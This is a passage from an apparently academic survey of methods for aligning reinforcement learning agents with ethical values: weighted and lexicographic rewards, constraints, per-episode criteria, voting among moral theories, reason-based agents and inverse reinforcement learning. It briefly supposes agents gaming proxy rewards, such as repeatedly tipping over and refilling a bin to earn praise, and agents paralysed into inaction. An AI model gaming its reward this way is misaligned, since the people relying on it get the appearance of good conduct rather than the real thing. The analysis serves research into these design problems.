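Rodriguez-Soto, Serramia and colleagues (2022), in *Instilling moral value alignment by means of multi-objective reinforcement learning*, start from a distinction in moral philosophy. Some actions are obligatory, some are forbidden and some are merely permitted, but others, such as acts of charity, are good without being obligatory. A list of norms cannot express that last kind of goodness, so their ethical reward has two parts:

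- The normative part, $R_N$, is −1 for each norm the agent violates, either by doing something forbidden or by failing to do something obligatory.
- The evaluative part, $R_E$, gives up to 1 point for a praiseworthy action, depending on how praiseworthy it is. Actions that are blameworthy but permitted get 0.

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues regard the two parts as equally important and add them. A policy is ethical if it never violates a norm and earns the highest evaluative return that any policy can earn. The task has its own reward, $R_0$, and an ethical policy is "ethical-optimal" if no other ethical policy has a higher task return. Under this demanding standard, if the delivery robot could help eight people but helps seven, it is not ethical, however many parcels it delivers. They concede that the definition may seem too restrictive, but defend it as a requirement for proving anything.

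The agent trains on the single reward $R_0 + w(R_N + R_E)$, where $w$ is the ethical weight. Let the ethical-optimal policy have a task return of $T^*$ and an ethical return of $E^*$, and let some unethical policy have returns of $T$ and $E$, with $E$ lower than $E^*$. The agent prefers the ethical-optimal policy when

$$T^* + wE^* > T + wE, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad w > \frac{T - T^*}{E^* - E}$$

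The numerator is the task return the agent gains by behaving unethically, and the denominator is the ethical return it loses. The weight has to exceed the largest such ratio among unethical policies. A largest ratio exists because a task with finitely many states and actions has finitely many policies that never randomise, and at least one of them is always optimal. Ethical policies all have the same ethical return, so the agent chooses among them by task return.

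This is consistent with the earlier result about strict priority, because the weight only has to make the right policy score highest in one particular environment.

If the agent can gain 20 points on its task by losing 1 point of ethical return, the weight on ethical return must exceed 20. If the same gain brings only a 1% chance of losing that point, the expected loss is 0.01, and the weight must exceed 2,000. For a chance of one in a million, it must exceed 20 million. The smallest risk with a worthwhile payoff therefore determines the weight, even if the gravest violation is a different one.

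Large weights and rare violations also make learning slow. With a weight of 2,100, the risky policy in the 1% case scores 20 points more than the safe one in 99 episodes out of 100, but 1 point less on average. If nothing else varied, an agent would need about 175,000 episodes to distinguish this average gap clearly from chance. A weight of 20,000 would cut this to about 500. But wherever some risk is unavoidable, a penalty that large would far outweigh differences in the task reward.

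### The public civility game

Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues illustrate the method with a small game in which two agents walk to work. The learning agent finds rubbish in its way. It can throw the rubbish aside, which is quick but hurts the other agent if that agent is standing there, or take it to a bin, which is slower. The learner gets 20 points at its destination and loses 1 on every other step. It also loses 1 ethical point for hitting the other agent, which violates a norm, and gains 1 for using the bin.

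Their algorithm first computes the policies that are best for some positive weights. In this game there are three.

| Policy | Task return | Ethical return | Best when the ethical weight is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unethical: throws the rubbish aside regardless | 4.67 | −0.50 | below 5.2 |
| Regimented: obeys the norm but does no more than it must | 1.43 | 0.12 | between 5.2 and 7 |
| Ethical: takes the rubbish to the bin | 0.59 | 0.24 | above 7 |

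The algorithm then takes the policies with the highest and second-highest ethical returns and finds the weight at which they tie. Here that weight is $(1.43 - 0.59)/(0.24 - 0.12) = 7$. Comparing these two is enough because, among the policies in the table, this ratio rises with each step towards the ethical policy. With a weight of 7.1, an agent using Q-learning, a standard algorithm, settled on the ethical policy in fewer than 1,500 episodes.

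The weight is kept as small as possible to limit interference with the original task, but this leaves almost no margin. At 7.1, the ethical policy beats the regimented one by 0.012 points. If the regimented policy's task return were 1.45 instead of 1.43, the weight would have to exceed 7.17, and at 7.1 the agent would avoid the bin whenever it could. The required weight also depends on the discount factor. It was 0.7 in this experiment, so a point earned on the fifth step counts for only $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$, which is the ethical policy's whole ethical return. A good deed that takes longer is discounted more and needs a larger weight.

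The method also does not correct bad proxies. Suppose the agent could tip the bin over and refill it. Each refill would earn 7.1 points, enough to offset the penalty for seven steps, ignoring discounting. By the paper's definition, an ethical policy must earn as much praise as possible, so the agent would have to keep tipping the bin over and refilling it to count as ethical.

The proof assumes that at least one ethical policy exists, on the principle that "ought implies can". Suppose a norm forbids the delivery robot to enter private gardens and someone has fallen over in one. Helping earns a point and trespassing loses one, so no policy can both obey every norm and earn the most praise, and the theorem does not apply. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues set genuine dilemmas aside, following the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that where there are good arguments for every option,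 a machine that chooses wrongly does no more harm than a person would. He may be right about harm, but conflicts like this one are a large part of what makes ethical rewards hard to write.

### A car with three values in order

A fixed ranking of values settles conflicts between them. In *Multi-objective reinforcement learning for guaranteeing alignment with multiple values*, Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues (2023) give each value its own reward and compare policies lexicographically. They treat the agent's task as another value, "achievement", which can never be ranked first.

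They prove that in any finite task, some set of positive weights makes only the lexicographically best policies optimal. The proof repeats the argument about ratios, starting with the two least important values. They find a weight that gives the more important one priority, add the two values together with that weight, treat the sum as the task reward, and do the same with the next value up. In practice, they find all the weights at once by linear programming, a standard method for optimising under linear constraints.

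The test case is a car on a small grid with two pedestrians, who sometimes choose at random where to cross or whether to wait. The car gets 14 achievement points for reaching its destination and loses 1 for each step that doesn't reach it. It loses 10 safety points for hitting a pedestrian and 10 comfort points for driving over a bumpy patch. Safety comes first, then comfort, then achievement. The ethical policy reaches the destination without hitting a pedestrian or a bump, and its achievement return is 6. A policy that maximizes only achievement gets 10, but it loses 20 points on either safety or comfort and 7.5 on the other, and the paper contradicts itself about which loss belongs to which value. The 7.5 fits safety, because the pedestrians move at random and the bumps don't move, and it would mean that the car hits someone on about three trips in four.

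The algorithm returned weights of 1 for achievement, 0.75 for comfort and 0.55 for safety, and a Q-learning agent learned the ethical policy. In the combined reward, the penalty is 7.5 points for a bump and 5.5 for a pedestrian, although safety ranks first. The linear program's objective does not rule out this ordering. It minimises the weighted total of the ethical policy, which is 6 whatever the weights on safety and comfort, because that policy loses nothing on either.

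The odd trade-offs are harmless on this map because the careful route gives up only 4 points of achievement. But a car trained with the same reward on another road might hit a pedestrian to avoid a delay of six steps. It would not wait even one step to avoid a 10% risk of a collision, because that risk lowers its expected reward by only 0.55 points. Anyone who read the weights as the designers' moral priorities would get those priorities backwards. The weights are incentives that work in one environment, and the designer has to recompute them for the next.

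Computing them can take hours. The tests used artificial grids with two to nine objectives. With seven squares along each dimension, four objectives took about 6 seconds, five took 49 seconds, six took 12 minutes and seven took nearly 5 hours. Part of this increase came from the number of states, which each extra objective multiplied by seven. Still, nearly every grid with more than seven objectives took over ten hours, which gives designers a practical reason to leave values out. Finding the candidate policies takes most of the time. If people later change the order of the values, the algorithm can reuse those candidates, and the remaining steps take a fraction of a second.

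*Multi-objective reinforcement learning for provably incentivising alignment with value systems* (Rodriguez-Soto, Rădulescu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the car's ethical behaviour depends on the order of the values. *Bridging the Gap between Value Alignment and Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Rodriguez-Soto, Osman and Sabater-Mir, 2025) proposes using multi-objective methods to design protocols for organisations with conflicting values and to train their members to respect those values. Other researchers have also used the car as a test bed. For example, *Learning the Value Systems of Societies with Preference-based Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to simulate a society with 14 different sets of priorities.

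The theorem guarantees that an agent that finds an optimal policy for the combined reward will respect the given order of values, as the rewards define them. The agent may still violate norms while it is learning, and the algorithm needs an accurate model of the environment, including its probabilities. The method also assumes that the values, their definitions and their order are right. If comfort were ranked above safety, the theorem would guarantee that a car endangers pedestrians when doing so avoids a bump.

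### Is the result moral?

Knoks and Slavkovik doubt that adding ethical penalties to a task reward makes an agent's decisions moral ones. They draw on metanormative theory, which studies what terms such as "right", "good" and "reason" have in common across ethics, law and self-interest. They argue that a reward function sets up a standard. A positive reward makes an action good by that standard, and an action is right if it belongs to the optimal policy. The task reward sets up something like self-interest, and morality is a separate standard, so it needs its own reward function.

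Knoks and Slavkovik illustrate the problem with a version of Pac-Man by Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues, in which the agent is supposed to do well without eating ghosts. The agent switches between two policies, one for scoring points and one based on demonstrations of the desired behaviour. But the rewards behind the second policy mix game points with penalties for eating ghosts. They conclude that this mixture represents neither morality nor self-interest, so there is no principled basis for calling the behaviour moral.

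It seems fair to judge behaviour by a standard that appears nowhere in the reward. If eating ghosts is wrong, a Pac-Man agent that never eats one has complied, however its designers combined the rewards. But a mixed reward does not contain that standard, so someone has to state it separately before anyone can check compliance.

A mixed reward also does little to explain an agent's decisions, as with the robot that smashed a vase. Knoks and Slavkovik give the example of someone who breaks a promise to meet a friend for dinner to save a drowning child. Saving the child is right, but the promise still matters, so the person owes the friend an apology. A reward vector would keep the broken promise as a separate negative entry. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes such vectors as a popular way to include a moral dimension.

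Partly for this reason, Knoks and Slavkovik prefer the approach of Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, although they have three complaints about it. The first is that a fixed order makes one consideration more important than another in every situation, while most philosophers think that relative importance varies. An agent should break the promise to save a drowning child, but perhaps not to help a child with a grazed knee. A weighted sum can handle this case if the penalty for breaking the promise falls between those for a graze and a death, but a strict order cannot, so the designer gives up some moral flexibility in return for the guarantee. Neither method by itself can handle a promise obtained by fraud, which may carry no weight at all. The designer would have to foresee such promises and record them in the state.

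Their other complaints concern achievement, which they regard as self-interest rather than a moral value. If it ranks above a moral value, the agent will sometimes learn to behave immorally. This objection does not apply to the car experiment, where achievement ranks last. Even when achievement ranks higher, the seriousness of the objection depends on which values rank below it. For example, few people would call a car immoral for driving over a bump to arrive on time.

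### Virtue and changing incentives

Ghasemi and Crowley object that rules are brittle in situations their writers did not foresee, and that rewards encourage an agent to maximise a total. They see virtue as a stable disposition, so an honest agent stays honest when lying becomes advantageous or when it meets new partners. They would therefore judge agents by changing the incentives or the partners and checking whether the behaviour lasts.

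The civility game does badly on this test. Suppose we double the task reward, to 40 points at the destination and −2 on every other step, and leave the ethical weight at 7.1. For the agent, this is the same as halving the weight to 3.55, well below 5.2. The original agent used the bin only because doing so earned slightly more reward, so an agent trained afresh on the new rewards would throw the rubbish aside even when it hits the other agent.

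The alternatives that Ghasemi and Crowley recommend still involve a trade-off, however. One of them, affinity-based reinforcement learning, gives the agent a template of virtuous behaviour and trains it to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}[R] - \lambda L$$

where $R$ is the return, $L$ measures how far the agent's choices depart from the template, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. In a role-playing game inspired by *Papers, Please*, a video game about a border inspector, agents chose the virtuous action more often as $\lambda$ rose, whether the risk of arrest was high or low. But $\lambda$ is an exchange rate between virtue and the task, much like the ethical weight, and a large enough task reward can overcome it. Someone also has to write the template. Ghasemi and Crowley acknowledge that choosing both is difficult. They also leave open whether any such method can avoid reducing ethical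 guidance to a single scalar, and suggest that if none can, the limitation may lie in standard reinforcement learning itself.

Their test is useful even to a designer who keeps the weighted sum. The designer can calculate the sufficient weight for each task reward the agent might plausibly face and use the largest of these weights. In the civility game, if the task reward might double, the ethical weight should be above 14.

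## Rules for choosing between conflicting objectives

Even when everyone agrees on what the values mean and the agent receives a sound reward vector at every step, the agent needs a rule for acting on that vector. Researchers have proposed several, including linear weighting.

The table below applies six rules to the delivery robot's four policies. Rusher averaged 10 parcels delivered, 1 person helped and 4 vases broken; Courier averaged 8, 1 and 0; Helper averaged 3, 8 and 0; and Drifter averaged 3, 6 and 1.

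| Rule | Choice |
|---|---|
| Protect vases first, then deliver parcels | Courier |
| Help people first, then deliver parcels | Helper |
| Help at least one person, then deliver parcels | Rusher |
| Deliver as many parcels as possible while breaking at most one vase per episode on average | Rusher in a quarter of episodes, Courier in the rest |
| Make the lowest of the three scores as high as possible, counting the vases left intact | Helper or Drifter |
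| Add up the scores after magnifying losses and shrinking gains | Helper |

All six rules start from the same returns, so whoever picks the rule decides whether the robot helps one person per episode or eight.

### Strict priorities and thresholds

Lexicographic order allows any loss in a lower objective for the slightest gain in a higher one. Shakerinava and colleagues compare it with two alternatives on a simple problem, in which an agent must reach a target and the direct route crosses an unsafe area. With a penalty for distance inside the area, the best path cuts through the edge of the area to save time. A limit on that distance can produce the same path, depending on the limit. Lexicographic order puts risk first and path length second, so the agent goes all the way around, as it also would with a limit of zero.

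Such an agent can be trained to learn a separate Q-value for each objective, which is the expected return on that objective if the agent takes a given action now and follows its policy afterwards. In each state, the agent keeps only the actions with the highest Q-value for the first objective, then narrows those to the ones with the highest Q-value for the second, and so on. Shakerinava and colleagues prove that, with exact Q-values and suitable discounting, this method gives a policy that is optimal from every starting state and never needs to randomise.

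Estimated Q-values and real risks are rarely exactly equal, so some algorithms treat values within a small margin as tied. Choosing the margin is also a moral judgement, because it determines how much extra risk the agent may take to deliver faster.

The same judgement appears in *MoralityGym* (Rosen, Singh and colleagues, 2026), a set of 98 small environments based on the trolley problem, the philosophical puzzle about sacrificing one person to save several. In one, a runaway trolley will kill five people. The agent can do nothing, flip a switch that sends the trolley towards three other people, or push a bystander onto the track, which kills the bystander but saves the five. The agent should flip the switch if the norm against personally harming someone ranks above the norm of minimising deaths, and push the bystander if the order is reversed.

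Rosen and colleagues turn each ranking into a score by giving the higher norm a much larger weight, 200 to 1 in this example. Reducing the chance of a push by one percentage point adds 2 points, which is more than the 1 point for saving all five people. Reducing it by 0.4 percentage points adds only 0.8, so saving the five counts for more. The weights are calculated from the smallest difference worth noticing, set here to 0.01. With the same setting and a third norm, the top weight would be 20,200.

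A threshold is a softer form of priority, in which the objective comes first only until it reaches a required level and then stops affecting the choice. All four of the robot's policies help at least one person, so with a threshold of one, the robot chooses the policy that delivers the most parcels, which is Rusher. With a threshold of two, only Helper and Drifter qualify, and deliveries fall from ten to three. Training works as before, except that the agent treats all Q-values above the threshold as equal, so it has no reason to help a third person, however easy that would be.

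### Limits on average cost

A constraint lets the agent pursue one objective freely as long as another stays within a budget. In the usual version, the constrained Markov decision process, the designer asks for the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}[R] \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[C] \leq d$$

where $R$ is the task return, $C$ is the total cost in an episode, such as the number of broken vases, and $d$ is the budget. A common training method puts a price $\lambda$ on each unit of cost and subtracts it from the reward. After each round of training, the algorithm adjusts the price:

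$$\lambda \leftarrow \max\big(0,\; \lambda + \eta(\hat{C} - d)\big)$$

Here $\hat{C}$ is the average cost in recent episodes and $\eta$ controls the size of the adjustment. The weight on cost rises when $\hat{C}$ is above the budget and falls when it is below. At any moment the agent maximises an ordinary weighted sum, but the algorithm finds the weight from the budget the designer chooses.

Suppose the robot may break one vase per episode on average. The penalty for each broken vase then fluctuates around half a parcel, where the best policy switches from Rusher to Courier. The best policy within the limit follows Rusher in a quarter of episodes and Courier in the rest, averaging 8.5 parcels. Shakerinava and colleagues point out that optimal policies under constraints may have to randomise, and that the best policy can depend on where the agent starts.

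This mixture breaks no vases on three days out of four and four vases on the other day. It meets a budget of one vase per day if the budget applies to the average, but not if it applies to each day.

### Protecting the objective that does worst

If we count the vases left intact out of eight, max-min gives Rusher and Courier a score of 1, and Helper and Drifter a score of 3. Helper and Drifter therefore tie, although Helper dominates Drifter. Comparing their second-lowest scores breaks the tie in Helper's favour. If we count broken vases as negative numbers instead, Courier and Helper tie for first place at 0. The result therefore depends on where the designer sets the zero point.

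Vamplew and colleagues describe gentler rules from research on fairness between people, which also work for values. The generalised Gini function sorts the scores and gives the lowest one the largest weight. Nash welfare takes the geometric mean of the scores, so (10, 0) gets 0 and (4, 4) gets 4. Doubling the unit for parcels multiplies every policy's Nash score by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. But a single zero makes the Nash score zero, however well the policy does on the other objectives, and the zero point has to be moved if any scores are negative.

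Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2021), in *Soft maximin approaches to Multi-Objective Decision-making for encoding human intuitive values*, propose a compromise between max-min and a plain sum. They transform each objective's value $x$ before adding:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(x+1) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The logarithm shrinks gains and the exponential magnifies losses. In the robot example, ten parcels add 2.4, the first broken vase subtracts 1.7, and the fourth subtracts another 34.5. The agent may therefore accept a small loss for a large enough gain, but it strongly avoids large losses. The choice also depends on the units. If the designer recorded breakages in hundreds of vases, the penalty for four would shrink from 53.6 to 0.04, and Rusher would beat Courier.

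Smith and colleagues applied the loss-averse transformation to Q-values and compared it with a thresholded rule on four small tasks. All the agents eventually learned the tasks about equally well, so the comparison concerns mistakes made during learning. In one task, the agent carried bottles along a corridor and sometimes dropped and broke one. The loss-averse rule averaged 5.57 during training, against 2.55 for the thresholded rule. It still scored higher when the researchers multiplied the task reward by 100. When they instead multiplied the penalty for broken bottles by 100, it scored lower than the thresholded rule, at −4.33 against −0.21.

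Rules that protect the worst-served objective can also stop an agent from acting. With dozens of objectives, almost any action will harm one of them slightly, so doing nothing looks best. Smith and colleagues call this "decision paralysis". They suggest that the agent ask a person for help when the rule excludes the action with the highest total score across objectives and no other usable plan remains.

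### Averages and single episodes

Suppose two agents each score 30 points per episode. One commits one violation in every episode. The other commits none in nine episodes, then ten in the tenth. Both average one violation per episode, so a constraint on the average cannot distinguish them.

To tell them apart, we need to specify when the trade-off rule applies. Let $\mathbf{G}$ be the vector of totals for one episode, and let $u$ be the rule that turns a vector into a score. The average criterion and the per-episode criterion are

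$$V_{\text{average}} = u\big(\mathbb{E}[\mathbf{G}]\big), \qquad V_{\text{per-episode}} = \mathbb{E}\big[u(\mathbf{G})\big]$$

Suppose $u$ gives full credit for the points if there is at most one violation and no credit otherwise. Both agents score 30 under the average criterion. Under the per-episode criterion, the regular agent still scores 30, but the erratic one scores 27 because it gets no credit in every tenth episode. If $u$ is a weighted sum, the two criteria always give the same score.

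The per-episode criterion can also favour the erratic agent. If $u$ allows no violations, the regular agent scores 0 and the erratic one scores 27, since nine of its ten episodes have no violations. So the designer has to decide whether the first violation in an episode matters most or whether later ones make the episode much worse.

Deschamps, Chaput and Matignon (2024), in *Multi-objective reinforcement learning: an ethical perspective*, give the example of a delivery company that wants to keep two large clients. It scores its truck by the number of deliveries to whichever client gets fewer. Choosing one client at random each morning would be fair on average, but the other client would get nothing that day, as with the coin toss between doors A and B.

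To serve both clients every day, the truck needs a record of how many deliveries each has had. The designer cannot just take the minimum of the two clients' rewards at each step, because each delivery serves only one client, so the minimum is always zero.

### An experiment in a survival game

Singh, Ghasemi and Crowley (2026), in *Training and Evaluating Ethical Reinforcement Learning Agents on Per-Episode Distributions*, tested the two criteria in Craftax, a computer game in which an agent gathers resources, makes tools and tries to stay alive. They set up three dilemmas in which breaking an ethical rule was meant to help the agent score more points:

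- In No Killing, harmless animals are easy food, and killing one is a violation. The agent can grow plants instead.
- In Sustainability, wood is valuable, and each unit beyond the eighth in an episode is a violation.
- In Proportional Force, killing a hostile creature from more than five squares away is a violation.

They compared four training methods. One subtracted 10 points for a violation and, in some versions, ended the episode after the first or the fourth. Another used linear weighting, with five different weights on the ethical penalty. The third set a budget for average violations and adjusted the price automatically, as described above. The last used the per-episode criterion with the utility

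$$u = \sigma\big(12(k + 0.5 - v)\big)\,R - c\,v$$

where $R$ is the game score for the episode, $v$ is the number of violations, $k$ is the number allowed and $c$ is a charge for each violation. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ acts as a gate. With $k = 1$ and $c = 1$, an episode with 34 game points has a utility of 34 if the agent commits no violations and 32.9 if it commits one. A second violation closes the gate and lowers the utility to −1.9.

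Singh and colleagues gave the learning algorithm a reward at every step equal to the change in utility that the step caused. An agent with 20 points and one kill has a utility of about 19, and a second kill lowers it to about −2, so the reward for that step is about −21. Without discounting, these rewards add up exactly to the utility of the episode. The main experiments used discounting, which introduced an error of up to 3 or 4 points of return.

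The agent also received its accumulated game score and penalties as input, so that it could tell a first kill from a second.

The study comprised 183 training runs, with three random seeds for each setting. An agent with no ethical training scored 37.1 points on average and killed an animal in 95% of No Killing episodes. Every method lost between 5.2 and 6.2 points, or about 16%, when it avoided nearly all violations. The four methods were indistinguishable when the researchers plotted average score against average violations, but differences appeared when they compared agents with similar scores on No Killing over about 2,400 episodes each.

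| Method | Average score | Violations per 1,000 steps | Episodes with more than one violation | Average violations in the worst tenth of episodes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Per-episode rule, one violation allowed | 34.2 | 1.7 | 0.4% | 1.04 |
| Constraint on the average | 34.3 | 1.6 | 1.3% | 1.14 |
| Linear weights | 35.3 | 3.0 | 13.8% | 2.20 |

The agent with linear weights is hard to compare with the per-episode agent. It scored a point more and committed almost twice as many violations overall, so we would expect its worst episodes to be worse. With a stricter weight, linear weighting scored 32.9 and averaged 1.18 violations in the worst tenth of episodes. The constrained agent is a fairer comparison because its score and overall violation rate almost match those of the per-episode agent. The per-episode rule still did slightly better.

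Its advantage over the constraint was much larger on Sustainability, where the worst tenth averaged 1.14 violations, compared with 3.73 under the constraint. But one run collapsed in that dilemma, and the agents had little incentive to use their allowance because the penalty for a violation almost cancelled the benefit.

Singh and colleagues also tested whether the extra input explained the results by giving it to agents trained with linear weights. Those agents' worst episodes hardly changed, so the training objective seems to be responsible.

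An agent can stay within its budget and still behave badly. The per-episode agent was allowed to kill, and it did so in about half of the No Killing episodes. The paper gives both 48% and 56% for this share, and 56% fits the agent's overall violation rate better. Allowing two or four kills did not raise its score, so a designer would have little reason to set a larger budget.

Singh and colleagues also tried fitting a utility function to comparisons between episodes, using the Bradley–Terry model. A hand-written rule, rather than people, decided which episode was better. The fitted function failed on Proportional Force, where agents rarely broke that rule even without ethical training and no episode in the data contained more than one violation. For an episode with 40 game points, it scored three violations (−21.9) higher than one (−26.2). An agent trained on it lost about 1.5 points with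 no gain in safety. On No Killing, where some episodes in the data had as many as 11 violations, the fitted function worked about as well as the strict hand-written one.

All these results come from one game and from rules that the researchers wrote themselves. The rules are also crude. For example, an agent that shoots back at a distant archer violates Proportional Force, because that rule depends only on distance.

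Singh and colleagues argue that ethical violations call for the per-episode criterion because good conduct in one episode cannot undo harm in another. That is a good reason to count every harm, but the regular and erratic agents cause the same number of harms. If each violation is a dead animal, ten animals die in ten episodes with either agent. Preferring the regular agent requires a further reason, such as damage that grows when it is concentrated, or people who each have a claim to decent treatment every day. The preference also depends on where an episode ends, because the two agents would have identical records if we treated every ten episodes as one.

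### Voting between moral theories

A designer may also be unsure which moral theory is right. Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, give each theory its own reward function and a credence, a probability that the theory is correct. The simplest approach multiplies each theory's rewards by its credence and adds the results. Since the theories' rewards may have no common unit, Ecoffet and Lehman look for a voting system in which a theory's influence depends on its credence and not on the scale of its rewards.

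In one dilemma, a trolley is heading for a group of people, say ten. The agent can push a large man onto the track, harming only him, or flip a switch that diverts the trolley towards two other people. A utilitarian theory counts everyone harmed. A deontological theory, which judges actions by rules, counts only harm that the agent causes, and it treats pushing the man as worse than flipping the switch.

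Their first system, Nash voting, gives each theory a fixed budget of votes and trains a separate program to cast them in that theory's interest. Each program learns to put all its votes on the option its theory ranks highest. The utilitarian program votes for pushing and the deontological one for doing nothing, so the theory with the higher credence determines the outcome. The switch almost never wins, even when the credences are nearly equal and it looks like a sensible compromise.

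Their second system, variance voting, calculates the votes directly from each theory's Q-values. The vote for an action $a$ is

$$\sum_i C_i \,\frac{Q_i(a) - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

where $C_i$ is the credence of theory $i$, $\mu_i$ is its average Q-value across the available actions, and $\sigma_i$ measures how widely its Q-values vary. If this dilemma is the only decision the agent ever faces and the credences are equal, the votes are as follows.

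| Action | Utilitarian value | Deontological value | Combined vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push the man | −1 | −4 | −0.27 |
| Flip the switch | −2 | −1 | **0.49** |
| Do nothing | −10 | 0 | −0.21 |

The switch wins, and would win at any credence in utilitarianism between about 23% and 88%. Multiplying all the deontological values by ten changes none of the votes, but with a simple credence-weighted sum it would make doing nothing the best option.

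Variance voting is flawed because adding an option that no theory recommends can change the agent's decision. Suppose the agent can either let the trolley harm five people or divert it towards one. If this is its only decision, it diverts the trolley whenever the credence in utilitarianism exceeds 50%. Then add a "doomsday" button that harms a great many people, with a value of −300 for the utilitarian theory and −10 for the deontological one. The button makes the utilitarian values vary so widely that variance voting gives little weight to the difference between one victim and five, and the credence needed to divert the trolley rises to about 89%.

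Ecoffet and Lehman cite a theorem by the economist Kenneth Arrow, which shows that no voting system without randomness can respect unanimous preferences, ignore irrelevant options and avoid giving one voter all the power. The designer therefore has to choose which failure to accept, and also set the credence given to each ethical theory, perhaps by surveying the people affected. *Uncertain Machine Ethics Planning* (2025) instead ranks the theories and gives priority to the higher-ranked ones. Theories of equal rank represent moral uncertainty, and the agent needs another procedure to choose between them.

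### Deciding by reasons

All these methods give the agent numbers, which don't show why an action is better. Knoks and Slavkovik explain that much recent moral philosophy starts from reasons, meaning facts that count for or against an action. The fact that people are dying is a reason to donate to Doctors Without Borders, but the average height of its doctors is not. Reasons can vary in strength.

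In her master's thesis, *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture*, Lisa Dargasz develops an agent that uses reasons to work out its obligations. It has to carry a package across a narrow bridge. People on the bridge may fall into the water if the agent bumps into them, and anyone in the water drowns unless the agent rescues them in time.

The agent stores its reasons as default rules, which hold unless a more important rule overrides them. One rule obliges the agent to rescue anyone in the water, and another obliges it not to push anyone off the bridge. If the agent cannot meet both obligations, a priority order determines which one applies.

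The agent learns these rules from corrections. If it walks past a drowning person, a "moral judge" tells it that someone being in the water was a reason for a rescue, and the agent adds that rule. The judge can correct the agent's priorities in the same way. Separate components then carry out the obligations. A safety filter can block actions that would push someone off the bridge, while a neural network trained by reinforcement learning handles rescues. The network learns from rewards how to reach a drowning person, but the rewards do not determine whether the agent ought to attempt the rescue.

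This design makes decisions easier to explain, because the agent can report the fact and the rule behind each one. The rules also apply on any bridge with the same relevant facts, whereas the weights of a combined reward may need recalculating. But a rule about facts ignores probabilities. If rescuing people has priority over not pushing them, the agent makes the same choice whether a rescue carries a 1% or a 90% chance of knocking someone off the bridge. Dargasz discusses this neglect of consequences and suggests using expected outcomes to set priorities, which would make the priorities depend partly on numerical estimates again.

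Her own example shows how much depends on the judge. She writes that an agent that has learned to put rescue first would arguably be morally justified in pushing someone off the bridge to save a drowning person, but many people would disagree. She suggests that a group of stakeholders could act as the judge. In her experiments, however, the judge was a program with fixed rules, so she had to decide the priorities before the agent could learn them.

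## Inferring a reward function from demonstrations

The methods described so far require someone to state what good conduct is before training starts, through points, a ranking or a judge's rules. Many people who behave well could not do this. An experienced courier slows down near a school, makes way for a pram and can usually tell whether a stranger would welcome help, but she would struggle to list these habits, let alone say how many parcels each one is worth. *A Low-Cost Ethics Shaping Approach for Designing Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Wu and Lin, 2017) gives the example of a supermarket robot whose designer would have to foresee lost children, wet floors and older customers who need help. A demonstration, a recording of someone doing the task, can capture such habits even if nobody puts them into words.

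Inverse reinforcement learning looks for a reward that would explain a set of demonstrations. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced the problem in 2000. An agent could instead copy the demonstrator's actions directly, but copying gives little guidance in situations without demonstrations, such as driving on a street where no one recorded any, while a reward may still apply there. A good reward can also let the agent outperform the demonstrator, according to TU Berlin's lecture slides *Inverse RL*.

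### The maximum-entropy method

Most methods describe each trajectory $\tau$ by a short list of totals, $\phi(\tau)$, such as minutes spent and risk taken, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them. The task is then to find the weights $\mathbf{w}$. This requires an assumption about how people's choices depend on their rewards. The most common one comes from a 2008 paper by Brian Ziebart and colleagues:

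$$P(\tau \mid \mathbf{w}) = \frac{e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(\tau)}}{\sum_{\tau'} e^{\mathbf{w} \cdot \phi(\tau')}}$$

The sum in the denominator runs over every trajectory the demonstrator could have chosen. Better trajectories are more likely, but people sometimes choose worse ones. With only two trajectories, the formula is the Bradley–Terry model. The method is named after entropy, which measures how spread out probabilities are. Of all the distributions that match the demonstrator's average totals, this one has the highest entropy, so it assumes as little as possible beyond those averages. The formula applies when each action has only one possible result, and researchers use an extended version when chance plays a part.

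The algorithm looks for the weights that make the demonstrations most probable. It can do this step by step, because the slope of the average log-probability $L$ has a simple form:

$$\nabla_{\mathbf{w}} L = \bar{\phi}_{\text{demonstrations}} - \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{w}}[\phi]$$

The algorithm adjusts the weights using the average totals in the demonstrations minus the average totals that the current weights predict. Suppose a driver can get to work by route A, which takes 5 minutes and has a risk score of 1, or route B, which takes 3 minutes and has a risk score of 4. She takes A on seven days out of ten. Let $w$ be the weight on safety and $1-w$ the weight on time, so that A has a penalty of $5 - 4w$ and B has a penalty of $3 + w$. If the algorithm starts with $w = 0.5$, it predicts that she takes A 62% of the time, averaging 4.24 minutes and a risk of 2.13. Her actual averages are 4.4 minutes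 and 1.9. Her trips are longer and less risky than predicted, so the algorithm raises $w$ to about 0.57, where the predicted share of A is 70%.

A longer task has too many trajectories to list, so the algorithm has to work out how the demonstrator would behave under each new set of weights. This normally requires a model of the environment and a lot of computation.

### The adversarial method

Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning, which Justin Fu, Katie Luo and Sergey Levine developed, avoids solving the whole task again after every change to the reward. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* traces the idea to generative adversarial networks, in which one neural network produces imitations and another tries to tell them from the real thing. Here the agent imitates the demonstrator, and a second program, the discriminator, estimates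 the probability that a given action came from a demonstration:

$$D(s,a) = \frac{e^{f(s,a)}}{e^{f(s,a)} + \pi(a \mid s)}$$

In this formula, $\pi(a \mid s)$ is the probability that the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, and $f$ is a learned score that will become the reward. Training repeats four steps:

1. The agent follows its current policy, and the program records what it does.
2. The discriminator trains on a mixture of these recordings and the demonstrations, adjusting $f$ to tell them apart.
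3. Each of the agent's actions receives the reward $\log D - \log(1-D)$, which works out as $f(s,a) - \log \pi(a \mid s)$.
4. The agent improves its policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm.

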